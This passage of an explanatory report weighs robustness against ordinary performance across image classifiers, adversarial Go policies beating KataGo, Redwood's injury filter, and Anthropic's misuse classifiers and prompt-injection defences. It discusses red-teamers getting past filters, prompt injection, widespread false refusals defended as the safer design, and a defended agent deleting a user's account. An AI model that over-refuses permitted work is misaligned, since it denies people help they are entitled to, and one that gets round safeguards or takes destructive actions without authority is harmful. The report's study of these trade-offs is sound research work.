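| Zhang and colleagues, stripes | The budget is as wide as a stripe | Yes, for any classifier |
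| Yang and colleagues | Classes are at least twice the budget apart | None necessary |
| Nakkiran, first task | Developers consider only linear classifiers | Yes, but not if they also consider rounding |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Examples are few compared with the number of features | None necessary |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Examples are few, and training prefers small weights | No |
| Morris and colleagues | Classes overlap smoothly, and the budget is small | The boundary moves, but less as the budget shrinks |
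| Kumano | The budget is fixed, and some features vary more than others | Yes, even for the best robust classifier |

All these results require protection against every change within the budget, and a weaker requirement may cost less.

For colour photographs, there is good evidence that limited data and imperfect training cause part of the loss. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of the CIFAR-10 photographs it had trained on, but only 83.5% of new ones. The gap between ordinary and adversarial training also narrows as the training set grows, which would be surprising if overlap between the classes were the main problem. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved both ordinary and robust accuracy for some of the methods that Yang and colleagues tested.

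None of this rules out a remaining loss of the kind that Tsipras and colleagues describe. If ordinary classifiers get some of their accuracy from brittle cues that no robust cue can replace, the accuracy gap between ordinary and robust classifiers should level off above zero as training data increases. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and the gap at that size is still several percentage points, so the experiments cannot show whether more data would close it.

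## How much average performance do image classifiers and game-playing systems lose?

The theorems show when robustness must reduce accuracy, but not how much accuracy real systems lose. For image classifiers, the answer depends heavily on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The best robust model on RobustBench correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, 1.1 points less than the ordinary model on the same leaderboard, which has a design from 2016. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones, reports that the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. Compared with those, the robust model loses 5.8 points and makes about 13 times as many errors when nobody is attacking.

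### The gap since 2018

The table shows the progress of robust models on CIFAR-10. The attacker may again shift each colour value by up to 8 steps. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack.

| Robust model | Year | Correct when unaltered (%) | Correct under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
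| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Network trained with 50 million generated images | 2023 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Network trained with 300 million generated images | 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Accuracy under attack rose by almost 30 points in six years, and accuracy on unaltered photographs rose too. Part of the early loss therefore came from too little data and from weaker networks and training methods, not from the task itself. But the best ordinary classifiers also improved, from 93.57% in 2018 to 99.50% in 2020, so the best robust model is now 5.8 points behind, close to the 6.4-point gap for Mądry and colleagues' network in 2018.

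On ImageNet, the attacker usually gets half the budget, 4 steps per colour value. The top robust model in Bunzel's comparison correctly classifies 78.80% of unaltered photographs and 62.12% of attacked ones, while the best ordinary model classifies 91.0% of unaltered photographs correctly. The gap on ImageNet has narrowed. Robust models published in 2019 averaged 62.56% on unaltered photographs, 25 points below the best ordinary model of the time, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.35%, about 14 points below. The loss is largest on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs instead of ten. The best robust model there scores 75.22% on unaltered photographs and 42.66% under attack on RobustBench, while the best ordinary model scores 96.08% on unaltered photographs.

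The best ordinary models often have different designs from the robust ones, so Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. When only pairs with the same design were counted, the CIFAR-100 loss fell to 14.0 points and the other two hardly changed. Only two of the robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

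These averages include many old models, so they probably overstate how much performance is lost by making models robust with current methods. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts may have lacked, which would make the loss look smaller than it is. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024.

MeanSparse, one of two 2024 methods that seemed to narrow the gap further, adds a step to a finished robust network that removes small variations in its internal signals. Applied to the best network in the table, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and barely changed ordinary accuracy. But when testers replaced the new step with a smooth approximation while searching for damaging changes, accuracy under attack fell to 73.10%, below the original network's score, so the apparent gain was at least partly gradient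 masking. The top ImageNet model also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% accuracy under attack was measured with AutoAttack alone, so that figure may also be too high.

The other method, MixedNUTS, combines the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. It scores 95.19% on unaltered photographs and 69.71% under an attack adapted to the combination. A single robust network with the same design as the one in the mixture scores 93.25% and 70.69%. The mixture is therefore about 2 points more accurate on unaltered photographs and about 1 point less accurate under attack, and it requires running two networks.

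### Computing power and unreadable photographs

The 2024 record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know why CIFAR-10 remained unsolved and whether larger networks and more data would be enough. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images, then fitted formulas to the results. With perfectly realistic generated images, the formula would be

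loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The loss combines errors on unaltered and attacked photographs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains.

The formula also shows how best to divide computing power between a larger network and more training images. With 100 times as much computing power, developers should use about 9 times as many parameters and 11 times as many images. The previous best network was too large for its training data. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same computing power, scored about 1 point higher under attack.

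Computing power alone is unlikely to solve the problem, however. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, which is also their estimate of human performance. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of the time. Their best network took a little over 10²¹, so the forecast extrapolates almost a billionfold from a single family of networks. The exact figure is unreliable, but its size suggests that a practical solution needs better methods.

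To find out why the limit was 90% rather than 100%, they looked at the 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs on which the attack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 tried to label the altered versions. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 44%. The researchers classed 727 of the photographs as invalid because too few of the four could recognise the original object. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, which suggests that the attack had made the picture look like a different object.

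As with the vaccine refrigerator, robust risk counts such answers as errors. Without the 727 invalid photographs, the network's accuracy under attack rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The finding also weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that the categories in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart to avoid a trade-off, because a change of 8 steps can sometimes make a photograph ambiguous even if no other photograph in the collection is nearby.

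The estimate of human performance is rough because it is based on three people, all from the research team, and assumes they would have correctly labelled every photograph the network got right. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so the estimate doesn't show how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them.

Later work confirms that robust classifiers still classify pictures differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers labelled differently. One classifier might label a picture a lion and the other a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on about half of the pictures made to make it disagree with another classifier.

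The average had to be about 50%, because whichever label a person chose, one classifier in the pair agreed and the other didn't. The result shows only that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others. A test of 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures is more informative. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The difference is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because these pictures were designed to be difficult for robust classifiers.

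### Few examples and fine-tuning

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when there are few training examples. To see why, imagine that a developer has five pictures of a 3 and five of an 8, each with 1,000 faint background pixels that are light or dark at random. The chance that a given pixel is light in every 8 and dark in every 3 is 1 in 1,024, so there will probably be about one such pixel. An ordinary classifier may learn to rely on it, although it is useless for new pictures. Adversarial training discourages this because the adversary can easily change a faint pixel, so the classifier has to rely on the pen strokes. With 1,000 training pictures, such a coincidence would be practically impossible. Adversarial training would then bring no benefit of this kind, but it could still stop the classifier from using faint cues that do help.

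Robustness and accuracy can also rise together at the start of training and then diverge. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (ICCV computer vision conference, 2025), Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues took a network already trained on 14 million images and fine-tuned it on six smaller collections, without adversarial training. They used seven methods, which ranged from adjusting every parameter to adjusting only the last layer. On five of the collections, they repeatedly measured accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks that changed each colour value by at most 1 step.

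On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in about 256 categories, accuracy on unaltered photographs reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps for most methods. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%. The same pattern appeared with every method, but the fall was gentler on CIFAR-10 than on collections that require fine distinctions, such as those between 200 species of bird. Li and colleagues suggest that the network first relies on what it learned in earlier training and later picks up brittle cues from the new photographs. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they did not identify the cues. Even at step 400, the network failed on about three quarters of the attacked photographs, so stopping training there would be a weak defence.

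The sixth collection shows the same kinds of object in photographs, sketches, clip art and other types of picture. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the network on one type and tested it on the others. Accuracy on the unfamiliar types rose along with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off, so there was no trade-off this time. Adjusting every parameter worked best here, with a peak accuracy of about 73%, but it gave a below-average balance between accuracy and robustness on the other five collections. The choice of method might therefore depend on whether a developer is more worried about unfamiliar pictures or attackers.

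### Superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. Whatever one player wins, the other loses, so a perfect strategy guarantees the best achievable result against every opponent. The game itself therefore doesn't force a trade-off between average and worst-case performance, which gives some reason to expect that a program that beats the best human players would also be hard to trick.

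In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by playing against itself. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 99% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, and more than 97% when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs.

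The adversary's main strategy, the cyclic attack, works because KataGo evaluates ring-shaped groups of stones poorly and fails to stop the adversary from surrounding and capturing them. Human experts have learned to use the attack, and it also works against other superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had introduced the first, which starts a small share of training games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions typical of the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, because KataGo's type of network mostly processes the board in small patches and might miss the shape of a large ring.

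The table shows how often the adversaries won. Visits measure how much the defending program searches before each move, and about 64 are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research by FAR.AI.

| Defending program | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97 |
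| KataGo, December 2023 | New, cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New, cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New, "gift" attack | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New, cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | From the ninth round | 65,536 | 42 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New, cyclic attack | 512 | 81 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New, cyclic attack | 4,096 | 4 |
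| Vision transformer | Original, trained further | 65,536 | 78 |

The original adversary no longer won any games against the first defence. But further training, with 8% as much computing power as the defence had used, raised that adversary's win rate to 92%. The December 2023 version also had a new weakness. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating earlier positions.

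The nine rounds of training gave more protection. A new adversary beat the resulting program in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had beaten undefended KataGo almost every time at 4,096 visits. Even so, the adversary from the final round won 42% of games against a program searching far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the cyclic attack. People hardly notice the differences between these variations and find them about equally easy to stop, but the program did not apply what it learned from one variation to the next.

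The vision transformer had the same weakness, so KataGo's type of network is not the only possible cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play. A program that always plays against a copy of itself rarely meets an opponent who exploits their shared mistakes. Its win rate therefore measures its strength against good, ordinary play rather than against poor, unusual play like the cyclic attack.

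These experiments don't show that every Go program must have such a weakness. The adversaries could consult the defending program's network as often as they liked, and the defending program did not learn during the attack. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, so training on a large enough variety of attacks might work. But in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

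KataGo still plays extremely well after defensive training. In July 2026 it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who received a two-stone head start worth about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (2026). Kang Seong-jeon (2026) reported in South Korea's Electronic Times that Shin lost the first game badly and won the other two. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours per game. The match doesn't show how much playing strength KataGo lost through defensive training, but a program that can give the best human such a head start is still superhuman on average.

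In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese Go player with eight world titles, said in a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by pretending to play stupidly, even after giving them a nine-stone head start. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (2026) quotes him as calling this a bug in the programs, not a win through real strength. He gave no win rates, so his remark doesn't show how well the trick works against KataGo's latest version.

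### A story writer that avoids injuries

In 2022 the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research tried to build a story-continuation system that would almost never describe someone getting injured (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*). A language model continues a story, and a classifier estimates the risk that the continuation describes an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the continuation and tries again.

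On ordinary story prompts, the classifier reduced the share of continuations with injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%, even before adversarial training. The researchers could set a very strict threshold without noticeably reducing the quality of the stories. The classifier did reject some harmless text. For example, after a passage in which a character's face had been cut, all four versions of the classifier rejected a sentence about a cracked mirror.

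Ziegler and colleagues then hired people to write passages that described injuries but got past the classifier, and added these passages to its training data. Some of the writers had a software tool that suggested wording changes. After several rounds of training, the average time to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Performance on ordinary prompts did not get worse.

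Adversarial training made attacks harder with almost no loss in average performance, but it did not come close to eliminating failures. The failure rate on ordinary prompts was already almost too low to measure, yet a person using the tool could still find a failure in less than half an hour.

The small loss in average performance probably depends on the task. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so the system can throw out anything doubtful and write something else. An image classifier can't do this, because a photograph usually has only one right label.

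## What does protection against misuse cost the ordinary users of language models?

The most visible downside of protecting language models against misuse is false refusals, in which the system turns down a harmless request. Unlike Redwood Research's story writer, a chatbot usually can't swap a doubtful answer for a different one, because someone who asks how a snake's venom lowers blood pressure wants an answer to that question. Protection can also require extra computing power and make a model worse at tasks it is still allowed to do.

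### Training and filtering

Developers can train the model itself to refuse. They pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with useful answers, then adjust the model's parameters until it is more likely to give the right kind of answer to each. The model may instead learn to associate certain words with danger and refuse to tell a programmer how to "kill" a frozen program. The training also changes parameters that the model uses for other tasks, so it can make the model worse at them. As with other corrective training, the model may still behave badly in situations unlike the examples.

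Developers can also add a filter that reads the request, the answer or both. It typically scores each for how likely it is to be harmful and blocks anything above a threshold. Requests that pass get the same answer they would get without the filter, and developers can change the threshold without retraining anything. But the filter adds computation to every request, and Ball and colleagues proved that for some models, no filter weaker than the model is enough.

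### Thresholds and rare harm

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The table shows what a hypothetical filter might do at three thresholds.

| Block scores above | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 1,000 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 5,000 | 56 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 100,000 | 1,010 |

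At the middle threshold, the filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and only 0.05% of harmless ones. Yet 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common. If a share π of all requests is harmful, and the filter blocks a share h of the harmful ones and f of the harmless ones, then

harmless requests blocked for each harmful one = f × (1 − π) / (h × π)

If harmful requests were ten times rarer, this number would be about ten times higher, even though the filter was exactly as accurate.

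The last few harmful requests are the hardest to block without refusing harmless ones. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 blocks 20 more harmful requests but causes 4,000 more false refusals, or 200 for each harmful request blocked. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 blocks another 9 but causes 95,000 more false refusals, or over 10,000 for each.

An average rate of false refusals also doesn't show which users are refused. If one request in 1,000 comes from a virologist, and the filter wrongly blocks half of those requests and no others, the overall rate is again 0.05%. Virologists would find the service nearly useless, though most users would never notice the filter.

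### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's best-documented filters are its Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic generates artificial training examples for them from a constitution, a written list of what the filters should block and allow. This constitution is separate from the one that describes Claude's character. The list of allowed topics helps with security as well as convenience, since *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filter became less robust without it.

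*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of replacements for a 2025 system that used one filter for requests and another for answers, all aimed at misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reports that the 2025 system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. The first replacement was a single filter that reads each answer together with the request, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise but costs about 50% more to run.

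The next version used two stages. A small filter read all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one, which made the final decision. Frequent false alarms from the small filter were acceptable because they led only to a second check. The small filter cost about a third as much per request as the large one but handled ten times as many requests, so it accounted for about 77% of their combined cost.

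The final version therefore replaced the small filter with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to signals that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. If ψ is the list of signals at a given word or piece of a word, the probe computes

score = W · ψ + b

where W and b are numbers learned in training, and a positive score suggests harm. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the score over several neighbouring words. For example, scores of −2, −2, 5 and −2 average −0.25, so one misleading word does not condemn an otherwise harmless answer.

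Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. In the table, a weakness counts as serious if one method of attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each scoring at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Testers' queries | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per million queries | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 |
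| Single filter | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28 |

The final version costs less than 4% as much to run as the 2025 design, so if that design added 23% to the cost of computing, this one adds a little under 1%. When Anthropic ran it silently on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, some of which may have been harmful. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions, and this version had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses of the four systems.

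These results are good evidence that better filters can reduce false refusals, computation and successful attacks at the same time. Part of the early burden was therefore avoidable, as it was for image classifiers. The evidence on security is less precise than that on false refusals and computation. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, and by chance alone they would have found two or fewer about a fifth of the time. Expert testers outside the main programme also found methods that worked against the two-stage system on every question, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

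Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two kinds of attack on the 2025 design affected Claude Opus 4's answers to difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. A successful attacker may therefore get much worse help than an honest user, although the difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less.

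### One model, two levels of access

A refusal rate of 0.05% is possible partly because few people ask about weapons of mass destruction. Refusals are harder to keep rare in cybersecurity and biology, because millions of people work in or study these fields and much of what they need could also help an attacker. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) presented two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in both fields. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones.

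Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable's filters block most biology research and high-risk security work such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). Users still get an answer, but from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Claude Opus 5 for biology. Each false refusal therefore does less harm to users, so Anthropic can tolerate more of them.

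When Anthropic first released Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the filters to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the safety margin. With a wide margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only harmless material. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another security expert, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

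Biologists lost even more, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it retrained the filter, which cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Students and patients benefited most from the change, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

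Even a well-designed filter would cause some of this loss, because helpful and harmful work can require the same knowledge. Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the virus or bacterium it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme may send identically worded requests, in which case no filter that uses only the text can allow one and block the other.

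Checking who the user is can help when the request alone doesn't show whether it is harmful. If harmful requests are much rarer among vetted laboratories than among the public, a looser filter for them misses few harmful requests. But vetting excludes people without the right institutional backing. When Fable 5.1 was released, Mythos was available only to a set of US organisations. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers. Vetting also protects less well if someone steals a laboratory's account.

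Security teams at Anthropic's business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme, through a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. The product limits what the model does, so Anthropic depends less on guessing a user's intentions.

### How much the safeguards cost by November

For the next version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity filters intervened about 60% less often per session of the company's coding tool. Part of this reduction came from allowing the public model to look for flaws in software, rather than from a more accurate filter. Pogorelec reports that total blocks fell by another 55% with Fable 5.2, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

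These percentages show the direction of change but not how often users are still affected. A 60% reduction could take the share of blocked requests from 10% to 4%, or from 0.1% to 0.04%. The tests of Fable 5.2 also pooled all requests, so the rate among specialists could be much higher than the overall rate.

Benchmark scores better isolate the effect of safeguards, because Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. When a filter intervened, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 completed the task instead, so the 5.1-point loss already accounts for their help. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a related test of scientific research. The margin of error on that test was about 4 points for the earlier models, so a difference of 0.7 points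 could easily be chance.

For people whose requests the filters do block, the loss grows as the main model improves and the substitute stays the same. On the same science test, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, so a researcher whose request the filters rerouted from Fable 5 to Opus 5 may have lost little. Fable 5.2 scores more than twice as high as Opus 5, so the same researcher now loses a lot.

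Fixing one weakness can also make the service worse for everyone. Three days after the June release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. It then added a filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic says many weaker models could have found the same software flaws that Fable found for the Amazon researchers. If so, the filter makes the service worse for ordinary programmers without hindering attackers much.

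Developers can reduce false refusals by hiding safeguards, because hidden safeguards are harder for attackers to probe. Anthropic tried this with some of Fable 5's other safeguards, according to a statement that Willison (2026) quotes on *Simon Willison's Weblog*. The company said that hidden safeguards could be narrower and so produce very few false positives. But it called them "the wrong tradeoff" and replaced them within days, because it thought users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them and why.

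### When training damages an agent

Defensive training can make the main model itself worse, whereas a filter leaves it unchanged. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) studied training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. They tested three defences, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The agents had up to ten steps for each of 97 harmless tasks, such as finding a report or booking a hotel. Li and Zhao also added phrases that resemble attacks to about 30% of the agents' tool results.

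The table also includes a separate test, which asked the models to respond to harmful prompts and to harmless technical documentation.

| Model and defence | Valid first step (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless texts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, none | 96.9 | 86.6 | 82.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 22.7 | 80.4 | 37.4 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 52.6 | 63.9 | 26.7 | 24.6 |
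| Llama 3.1, Meta SecAlign | 94.8 | 85.6 | 68.0 | 0.2 |
| Mistral, none | 97.9 | 50.5 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Mistral, StruQ | 23.7 | 14.4 | 18.0 | 54.5 |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 53.6 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.1 |

Mistral with SecAlign completed only one of the 97 tasks. Many failures happened at the first step, before the agent had read any outside material, so the planted phrases could not have caused them. One agent that had tools for reading files replied that it could not access files. The models also reacted to single words. For example, Llama 3 with StruQ refused a passage on how to ignore spaces when comparing two versions of a program, apparently because "ignore" often appears in attacks.

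The damage varied greatly, however. Llama 3 with StruQ failed at the first step in 77% of tasks but completed 80% of them, so it usually recovered. Meta SecAlign completed only one task fewer than the undefended model, which was a slightly older version of Llama. These results show that defensive training can ruin a small model as an agent, but not that it always does, or that it does so in much larger models.

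Reasoning can suffer even when the model doesn't refuse. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) cites related experiments in which defended models cut their reasoning short on harmless tasks. Accuracy fell by up to 40% on harmless tasks from topics missing from the training data.

### The account that a defended model deleted

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* also argues that defensive training can make an agent less safe than its base model, which lacks that training. Its main example is a request to delete a user's account as part of a software test. The base model refuses, but the defended model deletes the account, "and does so 78% of the time across such attacks".

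*The Autonomy Tax* gives a single example in which Llama 3 refused to delete an account because it had no evidence that the person had permission, while the version with StruQ wrote a command to delete it. Across a whole category of attacks, the StruQ version complied with 78% of prompts, compared with 22% for the base model.

The prompts were not a fair sample. After testing six models on a larger set, Li and Zhao chose 289 harmful prompts, 160 because a base model had refused and a defended model had complied, and the other 129 because several defended models had complied. Choosing 55% of the prompts for the first reason would produce a large gap even if defended models did no worse on average. The gaps for Llama 3 were 45 and 56 points. Li and Zhao say they meant the collection to reveal kinds of failure, not to estimate overall performance.

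A fairer comparison used 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 refused 79.6% of the harmful prompts without a defence and 68.0% with Meta SecAlign. This drop supports the claim that a defence can make a model less safe, though the effect is much smaller than the account-deletion example suggests.

Even this comparison partly tests the defence on something it was not built for. Meta SecAlign expects developers to label outside material as untrusted. When Li and Zhao labelled the harmful prompts this way, the defended model refused 79.6%, the same as the base model, and its false refusals rose from 0.2% to 3.6%. They consider this labelling unrealistic because developers would have to know in advance which text is an attack, but developers can instead label everything that comes from a tool. Li and Zhao did this in another experiment, and the agent completed 89.7% of its tasks.

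The source of the deletion request also matters, because a defence against prompt injection should ignore commands in retrieved documents but still obey the user. The later paper describes the request as part of a document the agent had retrieved, while the original study presents it only as a request. If it came from the user, the example shows poor judgement about permission, not a failure to detect an injected command.

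Li and Zhao's stronger argument doesn't depend on these numbers. The harm in deleting an account depends on whether the person asking has the authority to do it, which the request may not show. No amount of training on text can supply that information, so Li and Zhao conclude that a separate mechanism should limit what an agent may do. The same argument weakens their example, because the base model lacked this information too. Its refusal would have been a false refusal if a tester with permission had sent the request.

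### When one success could be catastrophic

Anthropic defends its broad biology filters on the grounds that a false refusal frustrates someone, while helping to make a biological weapon could be catastrophic. It also says that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make such a weapon abilities unavailable elsewhere, and that without a broad filter it would have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months, which would have been worse for every user than losing help with biology.

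We can test this reply with the earlier example of three thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 blocks 9 more harmful requests and causes 95,000 more false refusals. If each false refusal costs a user $1 in lost time, the change is worthwhile when blocking a harmful request prevents more than about $10,600 of expected harm. If one in a million unblocked harmful requests leads to a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage, blocking one prevents $10 million of expected harm, and the lower threshold is clearly right.

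If the chance is one in 10 billion, blocking a request prevents only $1,000 of expected harm, and the lower threshold is wrong. Nobody knows the true chance to within a factor of 10,000, so the size of a possible catastrophe is not enough to determine the threshold. The cost of a false refusal also varies, and may be far more than $1 for a team developing a vaccine. In cybersecurity, refusals can directly reduce safety, because defenders use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said in a statement quoted by Pogorelec that Mythos 5.2 did roughly twice as well as the previous version on measures of success at finding flaws.

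The calculation also depends on what an attacker would do after a refusal. If a weaker public model gives the same help, blocking the request prevents almost no harm, even if the possible outcome is terrible. Anthropic's argument is therefore much more persuasive for advanced biology, where it believes Fable offers something new, than for the software flaws in the Amazon report, which many other models could find.

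## Can a system have good average performance and a worst-case guarantee at once?

The goal of adversarial training is a model that withstands every allowed change to an input, including changes that would almost never happen by chance. Developers can keep more average performance by tolerating a small share of failures. They can also keep a strict guarantee by letting a learned component decide only while a simpler method can still limit the damage.

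### Ignoring the rarest changes

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, relax the requirement. They choose a probability distribution over the allowed changes, such as one that makes them all equally likely, and a tolerance ρ. The classifier fails on a photograph only if more than a share ρ of the changes produce a wrong answer:

probabilistic risk = P( share of changes that make the classifier wrong > ρ )

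With ρ = 0.01, the classifier passes the test for a photograph if it labels at least 99% of the changed versions correctly. Like λ in TRADES, ρ controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but ρ is easier to interpret.

Gradient descent cannot easily minimise a count of failures, so Robey and colleagues minimise a tail average, which is the mean loss over the worst share ρ of changes. Suppose ρ is 0.05 and the computer tries 100 random changes to a photograph. Ninety-five give a loss of 0.1, and the other five give losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary average is 0.245, the tail average is 3, and the highest loss is 5.

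The computer can find the tail average without sorting the losses, because it equals

min over α of α + E[ max(loss − α, 0) ] / ρ

In the example, α = 0.1 gives 0.1 + 0.145 / 0.05 = 3. For each photograph, training draws random changes, adjusts α, and then updates the model's parameters to reduce only the losses above α.

Robey and colleagues also prove that the trade-off can vanish as the number of features, d, grows. Their task has two bell-shaped classes with opposite centres, and the adversary may change each input by a total of up to ε. For linear classifiers, the lowest possible probabilistic risk exceeds the lowest possible standard risk by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero, but does not shrink when ρ is zero.

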